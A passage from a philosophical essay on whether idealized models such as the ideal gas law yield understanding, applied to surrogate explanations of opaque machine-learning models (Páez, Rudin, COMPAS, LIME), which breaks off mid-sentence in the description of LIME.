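The quantity $Z$ is a sum over all the states the gas could be in, where states with higher energy $E$ count for less. The second step falsely assumes that the particles don't interact. Under that assumption, each particle can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are, so each contributes a factor proportional to $V$, and $N$ of them contribute a factor proportional to $V^N$. $\ln Z$ therefore contains the term $N \ln V$, whose derivative with respect to $V$ is $N/V$, and multiplying by $VkT$ gives $NkT$.

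Real molecules attract and repel each other. Without the false assumption, physicists get a longer equation, the virial expansion:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

The term with $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with $C$ for interactions among triplets, and so on. Suppose that $B/V$ is $-0.005$ for some gas in a large tank. The ideal gas law is then off by about 0.5%. If the same gas is compressed to a twentieth of its volume at the same temperature, $B/V$ becomes $-0.1$ and the law is off by about 10%, though including the later terms would raise or lower that figure.

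A strict factivist would have to deny that the derivation gives any understanding, because one of its premises is false. Few people take such a strict view. Quasi-factivists, among whom Páez counts Jonathan Kvanvig and Kareem Khalifa, require only that the account be mostly true and allow some peripheral falsehoods. Kvanvig writes that idealized models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense".

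It is hard to say whether the false premise about the gas is central or peripheral. The second step of the derivation fails without it, but including the interactions would change the answer for a thin gas by only a fraction of a percent. A quasi-factivist who accepts approximate truth can settle this by looking at the result. The ideal gas law is approximately true of the gas in the large tank and much less so of the squeezed gas, so the degree of understanding should fall as the pressure rises, which seems right. This leaves open what a physicist gains from the simple derivation that she wouldn't gain from the virial expansion, which is closer to the truth in both cases.

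Catherine Elgin thinks that the ideal gas model gives its users understanding, and that its falsehood is responsible. She calls such idealizations "felicitous falsehoods", and holds that a model only has to be true enough for its context and purpose. The ideal gas exemplifies a feature of real gases, somewhat as a paint sample displays the colour of a wall while differing from it in every other way. Her view fits the practice of physicists, who stop using the ideal gas law for highly compressed gases. But it is hard to say how the falsehood itself helps. If the model helps only because it displays a true feature of gases, a factivist can also use the example as support.

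Frigg and Nguyen give a roughly similar reply to Elgin. They argue that she gives up truth as the standard for understanding because she reads models literally, and that it would be better to give up the literal reading. With a suitable key, the assumption that molecules don't interact becomes the claim that their interactions make a negligible difference to the pressure of a thin gas. This claim is true, and anyone can check it by using the expansion and calculating how small $B/V$ is, whereas Schelling's model lacked such a check.

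Michael Strevens had already reached a similar reading of the ideal gas through his theory of explanation. He holds that understanding why something happens means grasping which factors make a difference to it. A good idealization may distort only factors that make no difference, and setting such a factor to zero or infinity highlights that it is irrelevant. In the explanation of Boyle's law, which is the part of the ideal gas law that relates pressure to volume at a fixed temperature, the molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Although this is false of real molecules, Strevens takes it to mean that their size and collisions make no difference to the law. He can therefore accept idealized models and still require that a correct explanation be true.

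Strevens's account handles the thin gas well. It also gives the right answer for the squeezed gas, where interactions make a difference and ignoring them is a mistake. But which factors make a difference depends on what one wants to explain. Collisions hardly matter to the relation between pressure and volume once the gas has settled, but they help bring it to a uniform temperature, so a model of that process should include them. Strevens's requirement is also demanding, because outside physics researchers often don't know whether the distorted factors make a difference, as Reutlinger and colleagues found with income in the Schelling model.

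Angela Potochnik's account is more permissive. She holds that science aims at understanding, that understanding often comes from seeing a causal pattern, and that idealizations help by removing whatever obscures the pattern. A model may ignore a factor that affects what happens in a particular case, as long as that factor is not part of the pattern the researcher cares about. The model needs to behave like its target only in the respects that matter for the researcher's purpose. For a gas at moderate pressure, where the ideal gas law is off by perhaps 3%, Potochnik can say that the law still reveals how pressure depends on temperature and volume. Strevens would have to say that the interactions between molecules make no difference to the fact being explained, which then has to be something coarser than the exact pressure. Potochnik's account probably fits more of scientific practice, but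 it makes what counts as understanding depend heavily on the researcher's interests.

De Regt, whom Páez also counts among the non-factivists, emphasizes skill. With Dieks, he proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises. She does not need the virial expansion for this, and it might even hinder her. Intelligibility is not sufficient for understanding, because astrology is intelligible too. De Regt and Dieks therefore also require the theory to meet the usual scientific standards, such as fitting the evidence, which the ideal gas law does for thin gases.

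### Whether the false parts do any work

These philosophers mostly agree that idealized models can provide understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this a consensus view and cites Elgin, Strevens, Potochnik, and Sullivan and Khalifa. But Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the false part of an idealization is merely convenient, and that all of its epistemic value (its value for getting at the truth) comes from the parts that are approximately true.

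Their argument has three stages, which the gas example illustrates. First, assuming that the particles don't interact shortens a physicist's calculation and makes it easier for her to notice that the interactions are irrelevant. Second, she could learn everything she learned from the idealized derivation without the false assumption. She could write down the virial expansion, observe that $B/V$, $C/V^2$ and the later terms nearly vanish when $V$ is large, and conclude that interactions are irrelevant in a thin gas. Third, the idealized derivation gives the right answer because it approximates the accurate one. If the terms had not nearly vanished, she would have been wrong to treat the interactions as irrelevant.

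Sullivan and Khalifa extend the argument to economics. Modigliani and Miller proved that a firm's value does not depend on how much of its funding is debt if markets are perfect, with no taxes and equal information for everyone. Real markets are imperfect, and the value of real firms does depend on debt. Economists use the theorem as a baseline. Since debt would make no difference in a perfect market, its effect in a real one must be due to taxes or some other imperfection. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that economists can also find the effect of debt statistically, from data on real firms, and that only such data can establish that the theorem is a baseline rather than a correct description of firms.

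Researchers have replaced the 30% rule in Schelling's model with preferences taken from surveys, allowed these to vary with age, income and education, and still found that preferences for one's own group contribute to segregation. If the surveys had shown that all segregation came from racist institutions or individual prejudice, nobody could have learned the actual causes from the model.

Someone could reply that Schelling's model was only ever about possibilities, and so gives how-possibly understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa accept this, because a claim about a possibility can be true. Moving house is not free, but people could live in a world where it is, and segregation could arise there without strong prejudice. A person who understands this has learned one truth about possibilities from others, without relying on any falsehood. How-possibly understanding therefore does not show that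 understanding can rest on falsehoods.

One objection Sullivan and Khalifa discuss is that making something noticeable has epistemic value in its own right, since many physicists might never have realized that the interactions are irrelevant without the simple model. (Khalifa once held a view of this sort and co-wrote a defence of non-factive understanding based on the ideal gas law, but he says in a footnote that he has changed his mind.) They reply that bias and illusion can also make things noticeable. They also imagine people who can recognize that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by accepting a story in which gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. If a falsehood were epistemically valuable whenever someone needed it to reach a truth, this story would be valuable too.

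In place of that principle, they propose that accepting a claim has instrumental epistemic value if the claim is approximately true and has valuable consequences. The Einstein example is effective against the cruder principle, but the replacement doesn't exclude useful falsehoods. As worded, it gives one way for a claim to have value. To exclude them, it would have to be the only way, and Elgin denies that it is. A defender of idealizations could also point out that the ideal gas helps nearly everyone who studies physics, and does so because of how it relates to gases, whereas the story about Einstein helps only people with a very peculiar mental block.

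The three stages also depend on having an accurate model to compare with the idealized one, and such a model can be very hard to use, as in Alisa Bokulich's main examples. In one, a quantum particle moves in a stadium-shaped enclosure and is unexpectedly likely to be found near a few paths that an ordinary billiard ball would repeat forever. Physicists use those paths to explain the pattern, although no quantum particle can follow one, since it would need an exact position and momentum at the same time. Bokulich grants that one can derive the pattern by solving the quantum equations numerically, but she thinks this gives little physical insight. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that numerical solutions can also show how the result would change under different conditions, and that a purely quantum derivation now exists and accounts for the success of the fictional paths.

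They explain why the simpler model nevertheless seems to give more understanding by distinguishing understanding a phenomenon from being able to follow a model, which they call the model's legibility. A theory can be perfectly legible even if it is crackpot, and nearly illegible even if it is accurate. They think people mistake the ease of following the ideal gas model for a better understanding of gases.

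Sullivan and Khalifa concede, however, that a model may give scientists understanding only if the scientists find it legible, and that sometimes only the idealized model is legible. For example, a student might be unable to follow the virial expansion but able to follow the three-line derivation. From the derivation she learns why pressure rises when the volume shrinks, and that the forces between molecules hardly matter at low density. Sullivan and Khalifa would say that she learned this from the truths in the derivation, and that the false assumption only made those truths easier to reach. But she had no other way to reach them, so "convenience" seems a weak word for what the assumption did for her. They answer that nobody has yet shown that legibility has epistemic and not just practical value. They present their argument as a way of shifting the burden of proof, and do not claim to have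 shown that a falsehood could never contribute to understanding.

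## What changes when the target is itself a model

The ideal gas law and the virial expansion both model gases. The ideal gas law is simpler but less accurate, and a physicist can test either one by measuring a gas. Páez holds that a toy model and a full-scale model in science normally share a target in this way, but that a surrogate's target is the model it simplifies. In the diabetes example, the tree models the forest, which in turn models patients.

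Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, imagine an email user called Alice, whose spam filter has flagged a message. She might want to know what distinguishes spam from normal email, or how her filter distinguishes them. Suppose the filter blocks every message containing the word "invoice". A faithful surrogate would include that rule. Alice could correctly conclude from it that her filter blocks these messages, but not that they are spam.

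Páez adds that most machine learning models, unlike full-scale scientific models, are built to find correlations that help with a prediction, whether or not these reflect causes or laws. A surrogate then presents some of those correlations in a simpler form. Páez sets aside scientific uses, which are an exception. Sullivan (2023) argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine learning models used in science are themselves highly idealized toy models of the world. Páez concludes that toy surrogates are a new object of study, which existing theories of understanding can't easily accommodate.

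### Páez's argument

If the tree were an idealization of the forest, philosophers could apply what they already say about idealized models in science. Páez considers Galilean and Aristotelian idealization. Earlier these terms meant distortion and omission, but he defines them by the modeller's aim.

A Galilean idealizer simplifies because the full calculation is too hard for now, and hopes to put the detail back later. A weather forecaster might treat each ten-kilometre square as uniform until a faster computer allows smaller squares. Páez denies that surrogates are Galilean, though they have a similar practical justification. The hospital's computer already performs the forest's full calculation every day, but people can't follow it. He argues that a developer who kept correcting the tree until no distortion remained would end up with the model she wanted to explain.

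Aristotelian idealization strips a phenomenon down to the factors that produce it. Páez classes Strevens's account as Aristotelian because Strevens requires a model to be right about which factors make a difference. To qualify as an Aristotelian idealization, the tree would have to include the features that make a difference to the forest's outputs and omit only those that don't.

Páez rejects this too, because of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the existence of many different models that perform about equally well on the same task. Surrogates with different features and weights can be equally accurate, and Páez says there is no known ground truth for choosing between them. But he thinks there could not be many correct accounts of the difference-makers, because a factor either makes a difference or it doesn't.

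He also rules out isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the parts of two things that preserves the relations among the parts. A decision tree and a neural network are different types of algorithm, and they may not use the same features.

He concludes that the relation between the surrogate and the target model cannot by itself explain what people learn from the surrogate, and that the account has to include the surrogate's users. He draws on the philosophers of science Ronald Giere and Mauricio Suárez, for whom a model represents a target partly because someone uses it to do so. On this view, the tree is a model of the forest partly because the developer intends it as one for a nurse or a patient. Suárez adds that a model must allow competent, informed people to draw specific inferences about its target. Zamora Bonilla (2025) calls such models "inferential prostheses".

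Mieke Boon and Tarja Knuuttila call such models "epistemic tools". Engineers often leave out variables they know about and could easily calculate, because including them would make the model cumbersome without improving it for the job at hand. But Páez also quotes Knuuttila's warning that if a model represents something merely because people use it that way, this tells us very little about how anyone learns from it. He answers that a surrogate has epistemic value because it enables people to use and manipulate the target model successfully.

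### Removing the distortions

Páez is right that surrogates are not temporary simplifications, and neither are toy models in science. Physicists still use the ideal gas law, although they have had the more accurate virial expansion for over a century. Nobody teaches Schelling's segregation model as a placeholder for a complete simulation of a city.

Removing every distortion from a surrogate doesn't always give back the target model either. Suppose the lender's model from earlier is a forest of 1,000 trees that approves exactly the applicants with high income and low debt. The surrogate "approve if income is high and debt is low" matches the forest on every applicant. It doesn't distort the forest's decisions, but it is a different model, which a loan officer can learn in seconds.

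Páez could answer that the rule and the lender's forest are the same at the level that concerns him. He limits surrogates to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which covers the outputs a system gives for its inputs but not the steps or hardware that produce them. The two are identical at that level, but a person has to read the function in some written form, and some forms are far easier to read than others. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it redundant. This lender would benefit from that redundancy, because it could discard the forest and keep the rule. Páez's point still holds for the diabetes forest, because an exact tree for it would probably be far too large to read.

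### Whether a ground truth picks out a surrogate

Páez's argument depends mainly on the claim that there is no ground truth for choosing between surrogates. His evidence is a passage in which Letham and colleagues, discussing their rule lists for predicting stroke, write that interpretable models are generally not unique because many may be equally good. But they trained their lists on patients' records, not on another model's outputs. Records are limited in number and contain chance patterns, so many lists can fit them about equally well. In the same passage, Letham and colleagues add that the lists they obtained from different parts of their data were "very similar", and that anyone who wants more stability should use the full collection of plausible lists.

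A surrogate's developer can get as many labels as she likes by querying the target model. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) uses this to make surrogate trees more stable. Before each split, the program estimates the probability that a fresh sample of queries would lead to a different split, and it keeps querying the target until that probability is low. If two candidate splits differ at all in how well they separate the target's outputs, enough queries will show which is better.

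Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the method to whole surrogates of any type. They define the best surrogate among a set of candidates as the one with the lowest average error in reproducing the target's outputs. To be 95% confident that another sample of the same size would pick the same winner over a given rival, a developer needs about

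$$n > \frac{2 \times 1.645^2 \times \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

queries, where $d$ is the observed gap between the two average errors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two surrogates' errors from one query to the next.

In the lender example, "approve if income is high" and "approve if debt is low" each disagreed with the lender on 50 applicants in 1,000. Suppose instead that the income rule disagrees on 40 and the debt rule on 60. The gap is 0.02 and the variance about 0.1, so roughly 1,350 queries are enough. If they disagree on 49 and 51, the gap is ten times smaller and the auditor needs about 135,000 queries. With the original 50 and 50, no number of queries will separate the two rules. Zhou, Xu and Hooker therefore cap the number of queries, and their program keeps whichever candidate is ahead when it reaches the cap.

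Ties between surrogates do occur, and Páez could cite this one. But there is still a fact about what the lender's model does. The auditor can take a refused applicant with high income and high debt, resubmit the application with low debt, and see it approved. She can also take a refused applicant with low income and low debt, resubmit the application with high income, and see it approved. Both features therefore affect the model's decisions. The two rules tie because the auditor allowed only one condition, so each rule leaves out one of the features.

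Suppose that everyone in this population with a high income owns a home and nobody else does. A third rule, "approve if the applicant owns a home", then also has 95% fidelity, although the lender's model ignores home ownership. For each rule, the last three columns of the table give the share of applicants for whom someone relying on that rule would correctly predict whether changing only one item would change the lender's decision.

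| Surrogate | Fidelity | Change income | Change debt | Change home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high | 95% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Approve if debt is low | 95% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Approve if the applicant owns a home | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Approve if income is high and debt is low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The income rule, for example, implies that a change in debt never matters, but such a change matters for all 500 applicants with high incomes. The home-ownership rule is worse than the other one-condition rules because the only feature it uses makes no difference. An Aristotelian idealization has to respect these facts about difference-makers, and the lender's model determines them whether or not anyone has checked.

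*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simple surrogate for answering a chosen set of causal questions about a target system, and scores the surrogate by its errors on those questions. Some sets of questions can't distinguish between incompatible explanations even in principle, so the explanations get equal scores. For example, questions about the lender's decisions on its actual applicants can't separate the three rules with one condition. If the auditor adds questions about changed applications, the lender's decisions on them expose the home-ownership rule and single out the rule with two conditions.

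Páez writes of "no *known* ground truth", which is fair for the diabetes forest because nobody can try every combination of 384 items of information. He goes further in *Axe the X in XAI*, where he argues that nobody can verify a neural network's internal weights, because many settings of the weights predict about equally well. That seems to confuse two questions. The data may leave open which setting training will produce, but the trained network has only one, and anyone with the file can read it. Páez grants that a true description of the model exists but considers it forever inaccessible to people. Yet the developer can read the individual numbers, even if she can't see what they jointly do.

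The Rashomon effect still causes trouble in practice. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker warn that many published surrogate trees may reflect the sample used to build them more than the target model. In their view this might be acceptable if the tree replaces the target, since the tree then produces the decisions. If people want to learn about the target from the tree, they need a tree that another run would reproduce. The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a single diabetes forest were far from reproducible.

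A forest trained on different patients might rely on different features. More queries can't reduce this variation, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker point out that only more training data can. The variation matters to a researcher who wants to know which features such forests generally rely on, but not to the nurse, who is asking only about her hospital's forest.

### Models of models in science

The claim that surrogates are a new kind of object also needs qualification, since scientists already build simple models of complicated ones. Large climate simulations divide the atmosphere and oceans into a huge number of cells and take a great deal of computer time. Researchers often summarize such a simulation with one equation for $T$, the rise in global average temperature:

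$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

$F$ is the extra heating, for instance from carbon dioxide, $C$ is the planet's capacity to store heat, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it sheds additional heat for each degree of warming. Researchers can estimate $C$ and $\lambda$ from the simulation's output. Suppose that doubling the carbon dioxide adds 3.9 watts per square metre in two simulations, and that $\lambda$ is 1.3 in one and 0.9 in the other. Warming stops when $\lambda T$ equals $F$, so the first simulation eventually warms by 3.0 degrees and the second by 4.3. A researcher can therefore use the simple model to explain that the second simulation warms more because it sheds heat less readily.

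Páez briefly discusses emulators of computer simulations, which he suggests calling meta-simulations. He sets them aside because both the emulator and the simulation are opaque, and a toy surrogate must not be a black box. But the climate equation isn't a black box, so this reason doesn't exclude it.

A better reason is that the equation has a second target, the Earth, because it follows, with some simplification, from the conservation of energy. If it fits a simulation but not the Earth, climate scientists learn something about the simulation. Similarly, *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which deals with emulators of simulations, insists that the aim is to explain the complex system and not the emulator. Palar and colleagues recommend that engineers measure an emulator's uncertainty and, where necessary, rerun the detailed simulation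 at selected points before relying on an explanation drawn from the emulator.

The diabetes tree has no such second target, at least without a further argument connecting the forest to diabetes. Another difference is that conservation of energy gives researchers a reason to expect the climate equation to work, while no theory of random forests predicts that a 31-node tree will approximate this one. These differences are real, as is the difference in having a lay audience, but none of them follows just from the target being a model. The forest is a model of patients, but it is also software that behaves in a definite way, and people can study that behaviour as they would study a gas.

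### The formal connection that Durán demands

The philosopher Juan Durán would not accept Páez's turn to users as an account of explanation. His paper *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* separates the structure of an explanation from its pragmatics, meaning who receives it and in what context. A doctor and a patient may need different information, but on Durán's view this does not affect what makes something a genuine explanation.

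Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report Durán's argument about post hoc methods. The nurse is learning from a second model, the tree, so she has no basis for applying what she learns to the forest unless the two have some formal connection, such as isomorphism or similarity. Durán complains that nobody spells this connection out. He compares post hoc explanations to using Ptolemy's astronomy to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Ptolemy's system reproduces the backward motion but wrongly has the planets circling the Earth.

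Knoks and Raleigh agree, and add that isomorphisms and similarities are "too cheap and abundant" unless someone says which ones count. A tree for sorting mushrooms could have exactly the same branching shape as the diabetes tree, which would make the two isomorphic if we ignore the labels, but nobody would learn anything about the random forest from the mushroom tree.

Durán's complaint is partly misplaced for global surrogates, because developers state and measure fidelity, which is a formal connection between the surrogate and its target. Fidelity is also a kind of similarity at the computational level. Páez denies any structural similarity because the two models may be different types of algorithm, but by his own account a surrogate isn't meant to match the target's algorithm.

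Fidelity alone is a weak connection between a model and its target, though, as Ptolemy's system and the home-ownership rule both show. It is enough if the nurse only wants to predict the forest's outputs for patients like those in the test. To tell a patient what would change the forest's output, she needs a tree whose output also changes as the forest's does when the inputs change, as in the last three columns of the table. Developers could measure and report that agreement too.

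*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes another connection, taken from constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory only has to fit everything observable. A surrogate must reproduce every output of the target model observed so far, with no guarantee about the rest. This is stricter than the usual practice, which tolerates some errors on observed cases. One refused applicant with high income and high debt would be enough to reject the income rule, and the diabetes tree would fail too. The standard therefore excludes most useful toy surrogates, yet it would accept a useless table that listed all past inputs and outputs.

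It may be better to accept an inaccurate surrogate and be more careful about the claims people draw from it. *Representation and Artefactualism* defends an account of representation that relies on neither similarity nor isomorphism but draws on the view that models are tools. The account includes a de-idealization function, which resembles the key that Nguyen uses to read Schelling's model. For the lender, a suitable key would turn "approve if income is high" into "the lender's model approves 90% of applicants with high incomes and none of the others". The debt rule would become "it approves 90% of applicants with low debt and none of the others". Both claims are exactly true in the example, so the two surrogates don't conflict. The home-ownership rule gets a true reading as well, so the key must make clear that it yields claims about proportions, not about what would happen if an applicant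 bought a house.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez responds to Durán's point about explanation by giving up the word "explanation" for these methods and recommending "understandable AI" instead. That removes the dispute about the word, but leaves open why someone who understands the surrogate tree should count as understanding the forest it approximates.

### Knowing what the simple model leaves out

Knoks and Raleigh see no reason in principle why a simplified model of a neural network can't provide some genuine understanding. They class Páez as an optimist, along with Fleisher, who defends surrogates on the ground that scientific models are imperfectly faithful too. But they point to a difference in what the modeler knows, which deserves more attention than the difference between models and the world. Someone who builds a simple model in physics or economics chooses what to leave out, so she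 knows how it is a simplification and has some idea how much the omissions matter. The builder of a surrogate doesn't know how the network turns inputs into outputs, so she can't say how her surrogate simplifies it, or when something the surrogate ignores might become important.

This is somewhat overstated. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 conditions, so at least 369 of the 384 items in the diabetes data don't appear in it. The developer can list those items and record how often the tree and the forest disagree at each leaf. But she can't tell from the tree what the forest does with the missing items.

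The physicist can predict much better than the developer how well her simplified model will work when circumstances change. She can use the virial expansion to calculate, before anyone compresses a gas, how much the omitted interactions will matter. The developer has no equation for how well her tree will match the forest at another hospital. Suppose the new hospital treats many patients with a condition that raises the forest's risk rating but was very rare among the test patients. The developer couldn't tell from the tree or its fidelity score that the tree might match the forest less well there.

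But the physicist has this advantage because of a well-confirmed theory. Schelling had no such theory, so knowing that he had left income out of his model didn't tell him how much income matters to segregation in Chicago. Toy surrogates are in a similar position to his model and other autonomous toy models, but they are easier to check. Nobody can rerun the history of Chicago with different incomes, while a developer who remembers to check can run the forest and the tree on the new hospital's records in an afternoon, even without the patients' diagnoses.

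### What users and purposes can settle

Users and purposes do explain some things that fidelity can't. The tree agrees with the forest exactly as often as the forest agrees with the tree, so the reason to call the tree a model of the forest comes from the developer's intention, not from fidelity. Purposes also help determine how large a surrogate should be and which errors are tolerable. For example, a surrogate for the pole-balancing controller should be right where a wrong push topples the pole, even if it then agrees with the controller less often elsewhere.

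When several surrogates are about equally faithful, the choice among them can depend on who will use the surrogate and for what. Páez borrows a classification of the people around a machine learning system from Tomsett and colleagues, which includes its creators, the operators who enter the data, the executors who act on the outputs, the people about whom the system makes decisions, and outside examiners. A patient may want a tree that features things she can change, such as smoking or cholesterol. An examiner may want to know whether the forest uses a feature that the law forbids. If two trees have similar fidelity, it is fine to give each person a different one. Letham and colleagues similarly regard the large number of good lists as an advantage of their approach because it gives users a choice.

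Suiting a person's purpose does not make a surrogate correct. If the lender refuses an applicant with high income and high debt, the debt rule is more useful to her than the income rule because it suggests paying off what she owes. But that advice is good only because the lender's model does respond to debt.

Páez requires a toy surrogate to approximate its target reasonably well, which is a requirement of this sort because it concerns the two models and not the user. His account is therefore less purely pragmatic than his argument about representation suggests, and the home-ownership rule shows why it needs to be. A loan officer could use the rule to predict the lender's decisions for years, as long as the applicants stayed much the same. But the lender would still refuse an applicant with low income and low debt who bought a house because of the rule. On a purely pragmatic account, we can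 say that the rule worked for the officer and failed for the applicant. To explain why, we also need the fact that the lender's model ignores home ownership, which is true no matter who uses the rule or for what.

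## The charge that surrogates only rationalize, and the replies

An applicant who buys a house because of the home-ownership rule acts on a reason that played no part in the lender's decision. Some critics think surrogates in general supply reasons like this, much as a manager who rejected a candidate on a whim might later point to a gap in his employment history. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection. Rudin (2018) gives the best-known version in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people who make decisions about parole or medical treatment, for example, should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones with surrogates.

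### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin writes that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched its target perfectly, it could make the decisions itself and nobody would need the target. An imperfect surrogate is wrong about some inputs, and with a fidelity of 90%, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, and therefore can't trust the opaque model either.

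This charge is too hasty, because anyone who can run both models on an applicant can see whether they agree about her. If the lender's model refuses her and the surrogate approves her, the lender knows not to use the surrogate to explain that refusal. People can also have good reasons to trust an unexplained model, for instance because it did well in trials.

Rudin's other, more serious complaint is that a surrogate, like the home-ownership rule, can agree with its target about an applicant and still give the wrong reason, because it may use completely different features.

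### COMPAS and race

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the features. Race had an effect in the linear model even after ProPublica controlled for age and criminal history, so it concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

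An invented example shows how a linear model can mislead in this way. Suppose a risk score is the square of a person's number of past arrests and does not use race. In group A, half the people have no past arrests and half have two. Everyone in group B has one.

| Group | Past arrests | Actual score | Linear surrogate: twice the arrests, minus 1 for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
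| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The surrogate reproduces every score in the population exactly, and it deducts a point for belonging to group B. But changing someone's group in the records wouldn't change their actual score. The deduction is there only because a straight line can't match a squared term. The example also undermines the claim that a perfect match makes the original unnecessary, since a surrogate can match its target on everybody in a population and still be wrong about the next person, such as someone in group A with one arrest.

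None of this proves that COMPAS ignores race, and Rudin claims only that it's entirely possible. An auditor could learn more by changing defendants' answers and rerunning COMPAS, but outsiders can't freely do that because it is proprietary. Ignoring race also wouldn't be enough to make COMPAS fair. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets Rudin has worked with, so scores based on them can still differ between racial groups.

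Rudin proposes that researchers call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's model would then be a summary of how scores vary with race among the defendants it studied, which is worth knowing in itself. The mistake was to treat the model as a description of how COMPAS calculates a score.

### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, bring a similar charge against explanations of medical systems. They write that the reasons in a post hoc explanation are not necessarily the actual reasons behind a prediction, or causally related to them. A doctor who reads such reasons is likely to falsely believe that she understands the opaque model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They also warn that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different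 explanation, and that a surrogate may make it harder to investigate a mistake. People tend to turn pieces of an explanation into a story and then trust it too much.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who may find it helpful to approximate an opaque model in many ways to generate testable hypotheses. Rudin makes a similar concession in passing when she describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. She says the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", by which she means an opaque model with a separate explanation. So even these critics accept that a post hoc explanation can help a developer find a fault. A developer who suspects from a surrogate that the network relies on a word can cover up the word and run the network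 again. A patient or defendant given the same explanation usually can't run such a test.

### What to use instead

Rudin offers an alternative to COMPAS, a list of three rules that the program CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

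COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks get each item wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with the three items the short list needs. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. With the short list, they could see which factors were missing.

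However, COMPAS is a poor example of the problem surrogates are meant to solve. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if the company published it. It is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex like the diabetes forest.

Rudin's case against complex models depends on the claim that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the features are meaningful. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let them find and correct errors in the data. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs an opaque model. She suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model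 where an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule she suggests would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

The stroke lists and the bail checklist support her on records of this kind. Images, speech and text are harder cases, since their raw features mean little to people. Fleisher notes that many developers see a considerable gain in accuracy from neural networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation, and Babic and colleagues say the same of medical images and genetic data. Rudin answers that some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy. But a network that people can partly interpret is still much harder to understand than a list of three rules.

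Readable models can also need explaining. *No silver bullet* argues that even when people can trace a decision through a tree or list, the reasons they find by inspection may include many irrelevant conditions. Suppose a tree approves an applicant after checking that she has a high income, owns a home and has low debt, but it also approves everyone else with low debt. Her low debt alone explains the decision, but she would have to check the other branches to know that. The paper recommends computing explanations without redundant conditions, which a program can do very efficiently for trees and lists. This is a fair correction to Rudin, but it doesn't help surrogates much, because an explanation computed from a surrogate, unlike one computed from the lender's own tree, may not be true of the model that made the decision.

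Babic and colleagues would sometimes use an opaque model without an explanation. If a neural network detects irregular heartbeats more accurately than any readable model, they would use it and have regulators demand good clinical trials. Many doctors prescribe drugs because regulators have approved them, without knowing how the trials went. But if a system decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, fairness requires clear reasons in advance, so Babic and colleagues would use a readable model even if it is less accurate.

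### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher sets out the rationalization objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the target model.
2. The surrogate is imperfectly faithful to the target model.
3. If both of these hold, the surrogate probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher chose this conclusion because it is easier to defend than the stronger claim that the understanding is fake. He seems to use "function" to mean the method of calculation, since otherwise the first two premises would be nearly the same.

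He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the first two are also true of idealized models such as the ideal gas, and people do learn from those. If surrogates are idealized in the same way, misrepresenting their targets does not by itself count against them.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the case that needs explaining, such as a refused loan application.
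2. Create many variations of it, for example by changing the income or the debt. For a photograph, grey out different parts.
3. Run the target model on every variation.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted variations count for more, and limit the number of features it can use.
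6. Report the features with the largest coefficients as the most important ones.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $M$ that minimizes

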